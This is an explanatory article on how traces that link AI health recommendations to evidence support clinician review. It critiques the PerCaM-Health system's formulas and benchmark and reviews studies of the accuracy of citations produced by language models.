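# How auditable traceability of AI-generated health recommendations supports clinician review, and where it falls short

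## What is a traceable health recommendation?

A traceable health recommendation is advice about a patient that a computer system issues with a trace, a record linking the advice to the evidence, data and calculations behind it. The advice may concern a drug dose, a referral or a daily habit. The usual reader of the trace is a clinician, who has to decide whether the patient should follow the advice.

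Early decision-support software needed no separate trace because it applied fixed rules drawn from clinical guidelines. Anyone with those rules could reconstruct how the software got from a patient's data to its advice. Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, contrast this with large language models, which generate text from statistical patterns and sometimes invent facts or references. A developer who wants traceable advice from a large language model, or from most models that learn from patient data, has to build in a trace.

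Consider a patient with raised blood glucose who wears a step counter and a continuous glucose monitor, a skin sensor that measures glucose every few minutes. An AI system advises the patient to walk 1,000 more steps a day. Khatibi, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *PerCaM-Health*, describe a research system that ranks five possible changes by their estimated effect on glucose, and 1,000 extra steps is one of the five. A trace for this advice could have three lines:

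- Population evidence: in a cohort study, each extra 1,000 steps a day went with 13% lower odds of developing dysglycemia (abnormal blood glucose) over five years.
- Patient-specific temporal evidence: over the past 14 days, this patient's average glucose was lower on days with more steps.
- Counterfactual estimate: with 1,000 more steps a day for the next week, the patient's average glucose would be 3 mg/dL lower than without them.

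The cohort result is real and comes from Ponsonby and colleagues. *Every 1,000 steps matter*, a study of Japanese office workers, cites their work. The patient and the other two lines are fictional.

### What each line contains

Population evidence is what researchers know from groups of patients. It can take the form of a published study, a guideline or a model fitted to a cohort. For example, the Indian Health Service's guideline *Diabetes Standards of Care and Resources for Clinicians and Educators* calls any increase in physical activity beneficial. A clinician reading a trace can open a study or a guideline, but with a fitted model there may be nothing to open except a table of numbers.

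Patient-specific temporal evidence consists of patterns in one patient's own measurements over time, such as a difference between their active and quiet days. It is easy to confuse with an average of within-person changes across a group. Velásquez Porras, Neyra Aranda and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerometer-Derived Physical Activity, Sedentary Behavior, and Continuous Glucose Monitoring-Derived Glycemic Variability*, monitored 140 adults with type 2 diabetes for 14 days and separated each person's day-to-day changes from the differences between people. For every 1,000 steps above a person's own average, glucose variability that day was 0.18 percentage points lower. Because this figure is averaged over everyone in the study, it is still population evidence for the patient with the step counter and does not belong in the second line, which is only for that patient's own readings.

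Those readings need provenance, a record of where each one came from, when, and what anyone did to it afterwards. They also need an availability time, which is when a clinician or a model could first have seen the result, not when the event happened. If a nurse draws blood on Monday and the laboratory reports on Wednesday, advice issued on Tuesday cannot have used that test, but a trace with only Monday's date would make it seem possible.

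A counterfactual estimate is a model's estimate of how an outcome would differ if the patient did or received something else. Of the three lines, it comes closest to what the clinician wants to know, but it depends on the most assumptions.

### Confounding and causal graphs

The main threat to the second line is confounding, a misleading association that arises because a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Suppose the patient had a bad cold for three of the 14 days and stayed indoors, walking little, while the infection raised their glucose. Those three days could produce the whole pattern in the second line even if walking had no effect on this patient's glucose. Velásquez Porras and colleagues lacked sufficiently detailed daily data on carbohydrate intake, meal timing, medication, adherence or stress, any of which could confound the association in the same way.

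A causal graph makes such possibilities easier to discuss. It is a diagram of variables in which each arrow, called an edge, stands for a supposed influence of one variable on another. To test their system, Khatibi and colleagues simulated patients from a graph with seven edges:

- steps → glucose, and steps → stress
- sleep → glucose, and sleep → stress
- stress → glucose
- inflammation → glucose
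- adherence → glucose

In this graph, walking affects glucose both directly and through stress. No edge leads into steps, which assumes that neither poor sleep nor inflammation changes how much the patient walks. The cold breaks that assumption because it needs edges to both glucose and steps. A clinician who remembers the cold can see which edge is missing. Missing edges deserve at least as much attention as the ones shown, because omitting an edge fixes the effect at zero, while including it allows an effect of any size.

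### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Researchers use the word "counterfactual" in two ways, and confusing them can turn a fact about a model into bad advice. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) defines a counterfactual as an if-then statement whose "if" part is untrue. Researchers who study causes choose the "if" and estimate the "then", while those who explain AI models choose the "then" and search for an "if" that would produce it.

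For the patient, write *s* for the usual number of daily steps and *Y*(*s*) for the glucose that would follow from it. The counterfactual estimate is the difference between two outcomes:

*Y*(*s* + 1,000) − *Y*(*s*)

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a model's input that changes its output in a chosen way, for example from "high glucose" to "normal".

*LLM-Powered Prediction of Hyperglycemia and Discovery of Behavioral Treatment Pathways* (2025) contains an explanation of this sort for a model's prediction of high glucose after a meal. Adding fiber flipped the prediction, and so did greatly increasing the time spent stepping without changing the diet. The paper presents such results as useful for personalized recommendations, but as Shmueli and colleagues point out, these explanations rest on correlations in the training data, which may not reflect causes. For example,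 a model might learn that people who frequently check their glucose tend to have high glucose. The smallest change that flips its prediction could then be to check less often, which describes the model correctly but is bad advice. The same mistake is harder to notice with steps, because walking more is sensible anyway.

A counterfactual explanation is also easier to check than a counterfactual estimate, because an engineer can change the input and run the model again. Nobody can check an estimate this way, since the patient lives through next week only once, either with the extra steps or without them. For this reason, causal research usually relies on group averages. For a single patient, the closest substitute is an N-of-1 trial, in which the patient alternates between treatments in a planned order.

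In practice the arithmetic can look the same, since a program may well compute the 3 mg/dL by raising the step count in its model and running the model forward. The result is an estimate about the patient only if we also assume that the model's edges are real influences and that its variables cover the major confounders. Where that assumption fails, Khatibi and colleagues want readers to treat their system's output only as a prediction that responds to the input.

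### Review before, audit after

Counterfactual explanations are suited to examining models. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that an explanation need not be clinically plausible for this purpose, since the aim is to understand the classifier's decision and not the disease. Examining models is an auditor's job, and auditors need different things from a trace than clinicians do.

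Clinician review is a clinician's judgement of a recommendation before anyone acts on it. An audit is a later examination of how a system produced a recommendation and how people used it. Whatever the law requires, a clinician reviewing the walking advice may have only a minute to see what the advice is based on, how recent the data are, and whether it fits what the clinician already knows, such as the cold or a foot ulcer. An auditor, who may have days, needs everything as it stood when the system issued the advice, including details that would only distract the clinician.

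Alu and Oluwadare propose, but have not built, a single system to serve both. The clinician would see a short recommendation with a few strong citations and could expand it for more. In the background, a log would store the time, the user, the session, the question, the patient data the system read, the documents it retrieved, the chain of inference and an identifier for the final output. An auditor reviewing the walking advice would also want the model version and the clinician's eventual decision, neither of which is on that list.

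The proposed log stores patient data only as hashes, which are digital fingerprints. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a given step count is the one the system used, but cannot recover the count from the hash. If the step counter later corrects Tuesday's count from 3,000 to 6,000 and the hospital keeps only the corrected figure, the auditor can tell that the figure changed but not what it was originally.

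### Five functions of traceability

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (Peng and Feng, 2026), a conceptual paper about health information from generative AI, defines traceability as the ability to follow an important claim back to its support. The paper distinguishes this from auditability, which is about examining records in retrospect, and from explainability, which is about how or why a system produced an output and need not involve evidence for it. It divides traceability into five functions, which give a more detailed list of what a trace should make possible.

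| Function | What a reader can follow | In the walking example |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Who or what generated, retrieved, reviewed or published the output, and when | The name of the system, the time of the advice, and whether a person has reviewed it |
| Claim | Which source supports which statement | A link from "13% lower odds" to the cohort study, and from the patient's pattern to the 14 days of readings |
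| Evidence | Why a source is relevant and where its limits lie | The study's design, date and population |
| Procedure | How the system produced the output | The model version, the treatment of missing readings, and the calculation behind the 3 mg/dL |
| Correction | What changed later, and why | A notice that the patient's step counts were wrong, or that new trials have altered the first line |

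The example is weakest on evidence. The cohort result is about people who go on to develop dysglycemia, but this patient already has raised glucose. *Step counter use in type 2 diabetes* (Qiu, Cai and colleagues, 2014) pooled randomized trials in people with type 2 diabetes. Patients who received step counters walked 1,822 more steps a day than the control groups, but their HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over the previous two to three months, did not improve. A trace that had a working link to the cohort but omitted these trials would do well on origin and claim and still leave the clinician too optimistic. Peng and Feng distinguish three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for this person and this decision. An ordinary citation often shows only that the source exists.

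Nobody has yet tested the five functions as a set, and Peng and Feng were writing about public health information, not hospital software. The functions suit population evidence best. The patient's own pattern comes from two devices, whose data have no study design or publication date but can be checked for wear time, gaps and delayed uploads. The 3 mg/dL figure has no source outside the model, so nearly everything a clinician could check about it falls under procedure.

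### Systems that produce traces

Existing systems tend to cover some parts of the trace well and others poorly. Language models that retrieve and cite sources mostly supply population evidence. The software searches a library of documents, and the model writes an answer that cites what the search found. Alu and Oluwadare build on the example of OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions in this way.

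Wearable-based coaches start with one person's measurements. In *Personalized Counterfactual Framework*, Subramanian and Rahmani (2025) use data from similar patients and look for cause and effect in daily physiological changes. They then predict how a person's heart rate and their sleep, readiness and activity scores would respond to a hypothetical change. They suggest that clinicians could preview an intervention this way on a monitoring dashboard, but they had not yet compared the predictions with what happens when people make the change.

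Models with an explicit causal graph, such as PerCaM-Health, can fill in all three lines because the same graph connects the cohort, the patient and the estimate. The evidence that PerCaM-Health works comes from simulated patients.

### Three tests for a trace

Faithfulness is how closely a trace matches what the system computed, regardless of whether the system is right. For example, a language model might recommend walking because most text about diabetes does, and the software might then find a cohort study and attach it. Every statement in the trace could be correct even though the study played no part in the advice. Faithfulness is easier to achieve in systems that follow explicit rules. Das, Sil and Sarkar (2026), in *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*, generated explanations from a rule-based engine and made 203,202 numerical comparisons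 across their data sheets, all of which agreed. Their records also distinguish "measured, and nothing found" from "never measured". Merging these states changed 20 sets of recommended actions and removed 10 calls for urgent review.

A trace can faithfully record how the system reached a recommendation even when the underlying data don't represent the patient. The data might include step counts from a phone that spent the day on a desk, results from a cohort of people quite unlike the patient, or readings from three days when the patient had a cold. If the system had no data on the cold, the trace wouldn't show it, so the clinician has to ask the patient about recent illness.

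Peng and Feng call traceability nominal when a path to the evidence merely exists, and effective when the intended reader, here a busy clinician, can follow and understand it with effort in proportion to the decision. A minute is reasonable for checking advice to walk a little more, and a change of insulin dose deserves longer. A path that runs through a paywall and a technical log is too hard to follow in either case. The likely result is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. A long list of references may make this worse, as Peng and Feng suspect that when checking is laborious, people treat the presence of citations as a reason to stop looking.

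## How does one system trace a recommendation from a cohort to a patient?

PerCaM-Health, the research system that lists 1,000 extra steps among its possible actions, works in stages and saves a readable file at each one. Khatibi and colleagues publish most of its formulas and settings, so anyone can follow the walking advice from the cohort to the patient and see that the patient's own data come in late and can change very little.

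| Stage | What the system does | What it saves | Size in the published run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-state table | Puts each patient's readings in order of time | One row per patient and time step | 7,200 rows |
| Population graph | Learns one causal graph for the whole cohort | A list of edges with weights | 15 edges |
| Patient adaptation | Adjusts the weights for each patient | A list of edges for each patient | 120 graphs |
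| Rolling windows | Adjusts the weights again for successive periods | Edge weights for each period | 16 windows per patient |
| Latent states | Scores each window for health risk | A table of risk states | 1,920 rows |
| Counterfactual estimates | Estimates how five actions would change glucose | One row per patient, window and action | 9,600 rows |
| Recommendations | Ranks the actions and writes an explanation | A ranked list | 5,620 rows |

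### The patient table and the cohort graph

The patient-state table follows six variables over time: steps, sleep, adherence, stress, inflammation and glucose. When a reading is missing, the system copies the patient's earlier value forward or a later value backward, and if the patient has neither, it uses the cohort's median. Copying backward can misrepresent when a value became available. If Tuesday's glucose is missing and the system fills the gap with Wednesday's, advice dated Tuesday will appear to rest on a reading that nobody had yet. The paper describes no flag for filled-in values. Its simulated patients have no gaps, so its results don't show how much this matters.

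The system then learns one graph for the whole cohort. Six variables allow 30 possible edges, and each edge gets a weight between 0 and 1. During training, the system adjusts these weights, along with a set of coefficients, to predict each variable from the two previous time steps. This follows the idea of Granger causality, where an edge from steps to glucose is justified if past step counts improve the prediction of glucose. Training also penalizes graphs that have many edges, contain loops or conflict with medical knowledge.

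The system also uses medical knowledge to set the weights before training. An edge that the developers consider medically plausible starts at about 0.21, compared with about 0.08 for an ordinary edge. After training, the system exports the 15 edges with the largest weights.

Each edge in the exported file has four fields: source, target, weight and method name. Khatibi and colleagues say an auditor can break down each edge into contributions from the cohort, prior knowledge, the patient and the time window. But the fields don't separate the contribution of the cohort's data from that of prior knowledge. For the walking advice, the first line of the trace comes entirely from this file.

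An edge that helps prediction may not represent a causal effect. In *Composable Causality*, Ferdous and Gani (2026) built a toolkit that simulates time series with a known causal graph, and used it to test eight methods of recovering that graph. About two thirds of the edges from a simple Granger test were false. They connect this to a known weakness of such tests, which cannot distinguish a direct effect from one that passes through another variable. PerCaM-Health's cohort graph had a somewhat lower share of false edges on its own benchmark, at 8 of 15.

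### Adapting the graph to one patient

The system keeps the cohort's edges but adjusts their weights for each patient by running a regression on that patient's data alone. The regression predicts each variable from its supposed causes one time step earlier. For the edge from steps to glucose, it gives a coefficient *β*, which is positive if the patient's glucose tended to be higher after active days and negative if it tended to be lower.

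A formula then turns *β* into *δ*, the change in the edge's weight:

*δ* = clip( *ηβ*|*W*₀| + *ξ*(*ν* − 1)|*W*₀|, −Δ, +Δ )

Here *W*₀ is the weight in the cohort graph, *η* is the strength of personalization (0.20), and Δ is the largest change allowed (0.05). "Clip" means that the system cuts any result outside the range back to the nearest limit. The second term adjusts for *ν*, a measure of how much the patient's step count varies, but the published run set *ξ* to 0, so this term disappears. The patient's weight is

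*W* = clip( *W*₀ + *δ*, 0, 1 )

and the system deletes the edge if *W* is below 0.12.

Suppose that the edge from steps to glucose has a cohort weight of 0.50, a round number for the sake of the arithmetic. Two patients with opposite patterns would get these results:

- Glucose higher after active days (*β* = +0.30): *δ* = 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.50 = +0.03, so the weight rises to 0.53.
- Glucose lower after active days (*β* = −0.30): *δ* = −0.03, so the weight falls to 0.47.

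This is backwards, because the second patient's data support the advice to walk, yet the formula weakens the edge for that patient and strengthens it for the one whose glucose went up. It happens because *β* has a sign, while a weight measures only strength. The formula works as intended for stress and inflammation, which raise glucose. But five of the seven edges in the simulator's answer key are protective: steps and sleep each lower both stress and glucose, and adherence lowers glucose.

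The software may differ from the printed formula, for example by using the absolute value of *β*. That would strengthen the edge for both patients, which would still be wrong for the first. A correct version would compare the sign of the patient's coefficient with the sign of the cohort's effect. An auditor would need the code to check whether the software does this.

The mistake does limited damage because patient evidence has little influence. With a cohort weight of 0.50, the cap keeps every patient's weight between 0.45 and 0.55, however strong the pattern in their data. Patient evidence also rarely changes which edges the system keeps. If *β* lies between −1 and +1, patient evidence can move an edge across the 0.12 cut-off only when the edge's cohort weight is between about 0.10 and 0.15. For every patient, the system deletes edges with cohort weights below that range and keeps those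 above it.

Nor can patient evidence add an edge. If the cohort graph had no edge from steps to glucose, no amount of data from one patient could create it. Khatibi and colleagues accept that the system may miss rare mechanisms for this reason. They chose the rule because graphs learned from one patient's short record are unreliable, which is a fair concern, but other ways of sharing information between people are less restrictive. Kim, Fisher and Pipiras (2025), in *Joint modeling and inference of multiple-subject high-dimensional sparse vector autoregressive models*, split each person's coefficient into two parts:

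*β*(person) = *α*(shared) + *α*(unique to this person)

The unique part can differ from zero where the shared part is zero, so one person can have an edge that the group lacks. Kim and colleagues also provide significance tests for the shared effects and for whether people differ. They applied the method to brain scans, and it may need more data than a step counter and a glucose sensor provide in two months. Still, a clinician could use a test of this kind to judge whether *β* = −0.30 is more than noise. PerCaM-Health does not report uncertainty. With 60 time steps and five roughly independent predictors, the standard error of *β* would be about 0.14, so a coefficient of −0.30 would be suggestive but not conclusive.

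### Following the patient over time

A patient's response to walking may change, so the system also estimates the weights in rolling windows. Each window covers 14 time steps and starts three time steps after the previous one. Khatibi and colleagues don't say how long a time step is, but the simulated patients walk about 7,200 steps in each time step, which suggests it is a day.

In every window, the system repeats the regression and moves the patient's weight by up to 0.08. The formula has the same form as the earlier one, including its problem with signs, and the paper gives no value for the constant that sets its strength. The system then smooths the result:

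*W*(*q*) = 0.60 *W*(*q* − 1) + 0.40 *Ŵ*(*q*)

*Ŵ*(*q*) is the new estimate from window *q*, and *W*(*q* − 1) is the smoothed weight from the previous window. The first window's weight is its own estimate, since there is no previous window. If the smoothed weight was 0.53 and the new estimate is 0.61, the file records 0.60 × 0.53 + 0.40 × 0.61 = 0.56.

Smoothing keeps the graph from changing abruptly, but it also prolongs the effect of old events. The patient's three-day cold would fall inside five or six successive windows, and smoothing would let it affect later ones too. If the patient started a new drug, about two weeks would pass before any window contained only readings taken after the change.

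Short windows also give noisy estimates. Fourteen time steps give 13 pairs of consecutive readings, from which the system may have to estimate five coefficients. The standard error of *β* is then roughly 0.3 to 0.4, so a coefficient of −0.30 in a single window is almost no evidence of an effect.

Researchers who study activity and glucose in real patients have used far more data. *Conditional Independence Testing in Time Series* (2026) analyzed 12 people with type 1 diabetes, with between 3,231 and 13,888 usable readings from each. It tested whether recent activity helps to predict the next five-minute change in glucose when the model already has recent glucose, insulin, carbohydrates, sleep and the time of day. Activity helped both in the six people whose devices counted steps and in the six whose devices measured acceleration. The paper treats this as evidence that activity carries extra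 information about glucose, and makes no claim about cause.

The evidence for the acceleration group was also fragile. The researchers added random noise with twice the spread of the glucose changes and repeated the test 500 times. They still found the link in 97% of repetitions for the step-count group, but in only 10% for the acceleration group.

The same paper simulated an outcome whose past values affect both its later values and the supposed cause. Standard Granger tests then found false links far more often than the 5% they allow for. Something similar could happen if a patient with high glucose feels unwell, walks less, and still has high glucose the next day. Controlling for past glucose would help, but PerCaM-Health's patient regression, as printed, omits it because the graph has no edges from a variable to itself.

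### From a weight to a recommendation

Khatibi and colleagues describe the counterfactual estimate in two ways. In the main text, the system runs its model forward twice from the same history, once with the extra steps and once without, and subtracts:

Δ*G* = *Ĝ*(*t* + *h* | do(steps = *a*)) − *Ĝ*(*t* + *h* | do(steps = *a*′))

*Ĝ* is predicted glucose, *h* is the number of time steps ahead the model predicts, and "do" means that the model sets the step count instead of observing it. For the walking advice, *a* might be 8,200 steps and *a*′ 7,200. At each time step, the model multiplies the cohort's coefficients by the patient's current edge weights. The cohort's coefficient determines whether walking raises or lowers glucose, and the patient's data affect only the size of the effect.

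The appendix describes a simpler calculation for five fixed actions: walk 1,000 more steps, sleep half an hour longer, improve adherence by 0.08, reduce stress by 0.05, or reduce inflammation by 0.05. The estimate combines four things:

- the size of the change, divided by how much that variable fluctuated in the window (its standard deviation)
- the edge's weight in that window
- the expected direction of the effect
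- a multiplier based on the patient's risk state

The expected direction is an input. The developers specify in advance that walking lowers glucose, and the calculation cannot find otherwise.

This example uses the two earlier patients with opposite patterns. It assumes that "combines" means "multiplies", steps have a standard deviation of 2,000, the risk multiplier is 1, and the window leaves the weights unchanged. The patient whose glucose rose after active days gets 0.5 × 0.53 × (−1) = −0.27, and the patient whose glucose fell gets −0.24. Both patients receive advice to walk, and the advice is slightly stronger for the patient whose own data count against it.

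These numbers have no unit, so the third line of the example trace, "3 mg/dL lower", could not come from this calculation without a conversion, which the paper doesn't provide.

Dividing by the standard deviation also has the odd effect of estimating a larger benefit from the same change in steps for patients with more regular habits. Suppose another patient's steps have a standard deviation of only 500. The same 1,000 steps now count as a change of 2 standard deviations instead of 0.5, so the estimated benefit is four times larger. This scaling would make sense if the edge weight were the patient's own coefficient on the same scale, but the weight comes mostly from the cohort.

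For each window, the system keeps actions that lower glucose by at least 0.05 on this unitless scale, ranks them, and recommends up to three. The requirements for direction and size are both easy to meet. The developers supply the direction, so every action with an edge to glucose counts as beneficial. In the example with a standard deviation of 2,000, any weight above 0.10 meets the size requirement, and the system has already deleted patient edges below 0.12, so every remaining edge passes.

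This filter removed little in the published run. With 1,920 windows and up to three recommendations per window, the system could make at most 5,760 recommendations, and it made 5,620. That is about 47 per patient over 60 time steps. A clinician who spent one minute on each would need about 94 hours to review them all for the 120 patients. Many of the recommendations must be near-repeats, because consecutive windows share 11 of their 14 time steps. Showing clinicians only what had changed since the last window would reduce the review time considerably, but the paper doesn't describe this feature.

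### The benchmark results

Khatibi and colleagues tested the system on 120 simulated patients, with 60 time steps and the six variables for each. Halfway through, every patient enters a period with lower step counts, less sleep and higher glucose. A quarter of the patients also start a program at some point that improves their step counts, sleep and adherence. The paper calls this benchmark "semi-synthetic". According to *CausalProfiler* (2025), that term usually refers to data sets that combine real characteristics with simulated outcomes, but here the simulator also generates the patients' behavior.

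The main measure of graph quality, F1, combines the share of reported edges that are true with the share of true edges that the system reports. A perfect graph scores 1. PerCaM-Health scored 0.94, compared with 0.63 for its cohort graph alone and 0.84 for graphs learned separately from each patient. The best competing method, which also personalizes its graphs, scored 0.89. The average number of false edges fell from 8.0 in the cohort graph to 0.6 in the patient graphs.

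The system predicted the correct direction of an action's effect on glucose 96% of the time, and its explanations scored 0.88 for faithfulness. To see what each component contributes, the researchers removed them one at a time:

| Version | F1 | Temporal correlation | Direction accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Without the population graph | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
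| Without patient adaptation | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Without rolling windows | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Without latent states | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Temporal correlation measures how well the estimated weights rise and fall with the true strengths. The 0.00 in that column is unavoidable because it comes from weights that never change.

Removing patient adaptation lowers F1 the most, to 0.63, which is exactly the score of the unadapted cohort graph. Removing this stage seems to have also removed the 0.12 cut-off, which alone could have deleted most of the false edges. The drop in F1 therefore may not be strong evidence that the patient's own data matter.

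The starting weights may have decided which edges were kept. Ordinary edges started at 0.08 and medically encouraged ones at 0.21, with the cut-off between them. Training lasted 300 epochs (passes through the data) at a low learning rate. If each epoch made one update, which the paper doesn't specify, ordinary edges could rise only to about 0.10 and encouraged ones could fall only to about 0.17. The cut-off would then remove the ordinary edges and keep the encouraged ones for practically every patient, whatever their data showed.

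The paper doesn't list the encouraged edges. If they largely match the seven true edges, a high F1 mostly reflects information the developers supplied. Testing a version that applies the cut-off to the cohort graph and ignores patient data would show whether this is the case.

### What the scores measure

F1 would be a weak test of personalization even without this problem, because the answer key has the same seven edges for every patient. A method that deleted the same eight false edges for everybody would get a perfect score. The paper says each patient has their own edge strengths, but its printed equations use the same coefficients for all of them. The only differences between patients come from body mass index, baseline glucose, the program and chance.

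The answer key also does not match the simulator. In the simulator's equations, adherence lowers inflammation and inflammation raises stress, but the key omits both edges, so a method that correctly found them would lose points.

Direction accuracy has a more basic flaw, because all five actions lower glucose in the simulator and a program that always answered "lower" would score 100%. PerCaM-Health also receives the expected direction as an input, and the benchmark then checks its answer against that direction. The 96% therefore isn't evidence that the system can learn from data whether an action helps. A better test would include simulated patients for whom walking raises glucose and check whether the system detects this.

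Such a test would matter because the simulator contains a confounder much like the patient's cold. The change halfway through reduces steps by 350 and raises glucose. Because it isn't one of the six variables available to the system, walking looks more beneficial than it is. Direction accuracy cannot detect this error because it goes in the expected direction.

The paper also compares the average size of the estimated effects, and ranks methods higher when they predict larger falls in glucose. PerCaM-Health ranks first with −0.31. But a larger estimate is better only if it is closer to the true effect, which the simulator's equations give. In those equations, 1,000 extra steps directly lower glucose by 0.35 mg/dL in the same time step (assuming the simulator uses mg/dL). Because 60% of each change carries over to the next time step, the fall approaches 0.9 mg/dL if the patient keeps walking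 more.

Lower stress could bring the total to about 3 mg/dL. At average steps and sleep, however, the stress equation often gives a value below the simulator's minimum, in which case extra walking cannot reduce stress further. The true effect of walking in the simulation is therefore between 0.9 and 3 mg/dL for most patients, and the paper never compares its estimates with this true effect.

Ferdous and Gani show how to make that comparison exactly. Their toolkit saves the random noise from a simulated history, changes one variable, and reruns the simulation with the same noise. The difference between the two runs is the true effect of that change on the simulated individual.

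The benchmark counts an explanation as faithful if it mentions the edge, direction and latent state that the system used to rank the recommendation. PerCaM-Health writes its explanations from the edge, the latent state and the estimate, so a high score is expected. The paper doesn't explain the missing 12%. A language model given only a prompt scored 0.40, but it had no edges or latent states of its own to mention.

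The comparison with other methods also depends on the choice of simulator. DYNOTEARS, an established method for learning graphs from time series, had an F1 of 0.72 on this benchmark. Ferdous and Gani got an F1 of 0.99 with it on a simulator with simple linear effects, using 1,000 time steps and settings tuned with the true graph. Part of that success came from the simulator's tendency to give variables further down the causal chain more variance. When Ferdous and Gani put all variables on the same scale, the score fell to 0.82. PerCaM-Health also rescales its variables before learning the cohort graph, so it probably gains little from this shortcut, but a benchmark may contain others that nobody has looked for.

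*Position* (2025), a paper about how researchers test causal machine learning, warns against relying on a single random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a simulation. Another seed can give different results. Khatibi and colleagues do not report how much their results vary across repeated simulations, so it is hard to tell whether a lead of 0.94 over 0.89 would hold up. Ferdous and Gani recommend using synthetic tests alongside tests on real data, to diagnose how a method behaves rather than to confirm that it works.

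### The limits that the authors state

Khatibi and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They describe their evaluation as a controlled check on one benchmark they built, with few variables and patients, and say it doesn't establish clinical effectiveness or readiness for use. They suggest public data sets could provide a partial check even without a known causal graph.

*Personalized Counterfactual Framework*, which shares an author with PerCaM-Health, is a precedent for using real data, collected from rings and smartwatches that 20 college students wore for an average of 7.8 months. It also runs each simulation many times with different random noise to produce a range of outcomes instead of a single number. A range would be useful in the walking example, because "3 mg/dL lower" means much less if the plausible outcomes run from 10 lower to 4 higher. However, this range reflects only ordinary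 day-to-day variation, not uncertainty about whether the edge from steps to glucose is real.

PerCaM-Health does not provide uncertainty estimates, and Khatibi and colleagues list them as future work. For now, they want clinicians to treat the outputs as hypotheses to review and prioritize, not as instructions. No clinician took part in the evaluation, so we don't know whether clinicians would find the explanations understandable, safe or useful.

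## What can a clinician check in the population evidence?

The first line of PerCaM-Health's trace comes from a list of weights, so a clinician has no study to read. Other systems give a citation or the records of similar patients on that line, and each form of evidence allows different checks.

| Form of evidence | What a clinician can check | What is hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Cited study or guideline | Whether it exists, supports the claim, is current and applies to this patient | Studies and warnings that the system left out |
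| Association learned from a cohort | Whether its direction and size are plausible | Why the association arose |
| Group of similar patients | Who is in the group, how doctors treated them and what happened | Who is missing, and whether another definition of "similar" would change the result |

### Does the source exist?

Invented references are mostly a problem when models answer without search. Seifi and Seyfi (2026) turned off search in three chatbots and asked each for ten recent papers on each of ten topics in neurocritical care (*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*). Of the 300 references, 28% did not exist and 55% had at least one error. The share of invented references ranged from 8% for DeepSeek-V3 to 50% for Grok-4.

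Search tools largely solve the problem of fabricated citations. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated.

Some citations are too vague to check. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* classified 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 citations as general mentions of guidelines, without the details needed to find those guidelines. A citation that said only "Guidelines recommend regular walking" would have the same problem.

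A working link can also lead to an irrelevant paper, which a clinician would miss by checking only that the link opens. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 4.6 to cite a PubMed number for every claim about a set of rare neuromuscular diseases. Of the 577 numbers it produced, 94% belonged to real papers, but only 15% to papers about neuromuscular disease.

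### Does the source support the claim?

SourceCheckup (Wu and colleagues, 2025), an early large audit, found that 50% to 90% of language models' medical answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. The models it tested are now old, and it failed a whole answer for a single unsupported sentence. More recent studies count individual claims.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and studied the AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with the search results. They used a classifier to compare each cited statement with its sources. After correcting for the classifier's mistakes, they estimated that the sources supported 57% of the statements they could check (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%). Of all statements, 21% were factual claims with no citation. One overview included advice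 to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages recommended this.

Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found no relationship between how well the sources supported an overview and how accurate and complete it was. Overviews with no citations scored about the same as the rest. If a clinician finds that a source doesn't support a claim, the trace is faulty, but the claim may still be true.

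Checking is faster if the system shows the relevant passage. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models extracts from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and asked them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Eleven models attached accurate quotations to at least 90% of their claims, but the quotations often covered only part of the claim. Claude Opus 5 attached accurate quotations to 98% of its claims, but these fully supported only 37%. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78%.

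Usually the claim contained a detail that the quotation lacked. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the quotation recommended aspirin without giving a starting date. The missing detail was often elsewhere in the text the model had read. When Zhang and colleagues had another model search that text, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85%, so most of the shortfall came from quoting too little. However, a clinician with only a minute to spare can't search a guideline for the missing detail.

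Zhang and colleagues also looked for claims that presented an association as a cause, and found at most five per model. Their sources were guidelines, which consist largely of recommendations, so the models may have had few opportunities to make this mistake. A cohort study gives them more opportunities. If "went with 13% lower odds" became "reduces the odds by 13%" in the trace for the walking advice, a clinician could catch the error by reading the original sentence.

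Even an accurate summary of a guideline can repeat the guideline's mistakes. *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to compare claims with the titles and abstracts of cited papers, and ran it on about 57,000 citations in published guidelines. The model flagged about 5% as contradicting their source. Two reviewers checked 100 of the flagged citations and confirmed 32. If that rate holds for the rest, about 1.5% of the citations contradict their source. For example, one guideline cited a trial as showing that exercise before a knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the trial had found no lasting benefit.

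Jin and colleagues used the same model to check GPT-5's citations. With standard citation formats, 45% to 53% of the citations that led to a real paper did not support the claim. The check did not cover the papers' full text, which might have supported some of these claims.

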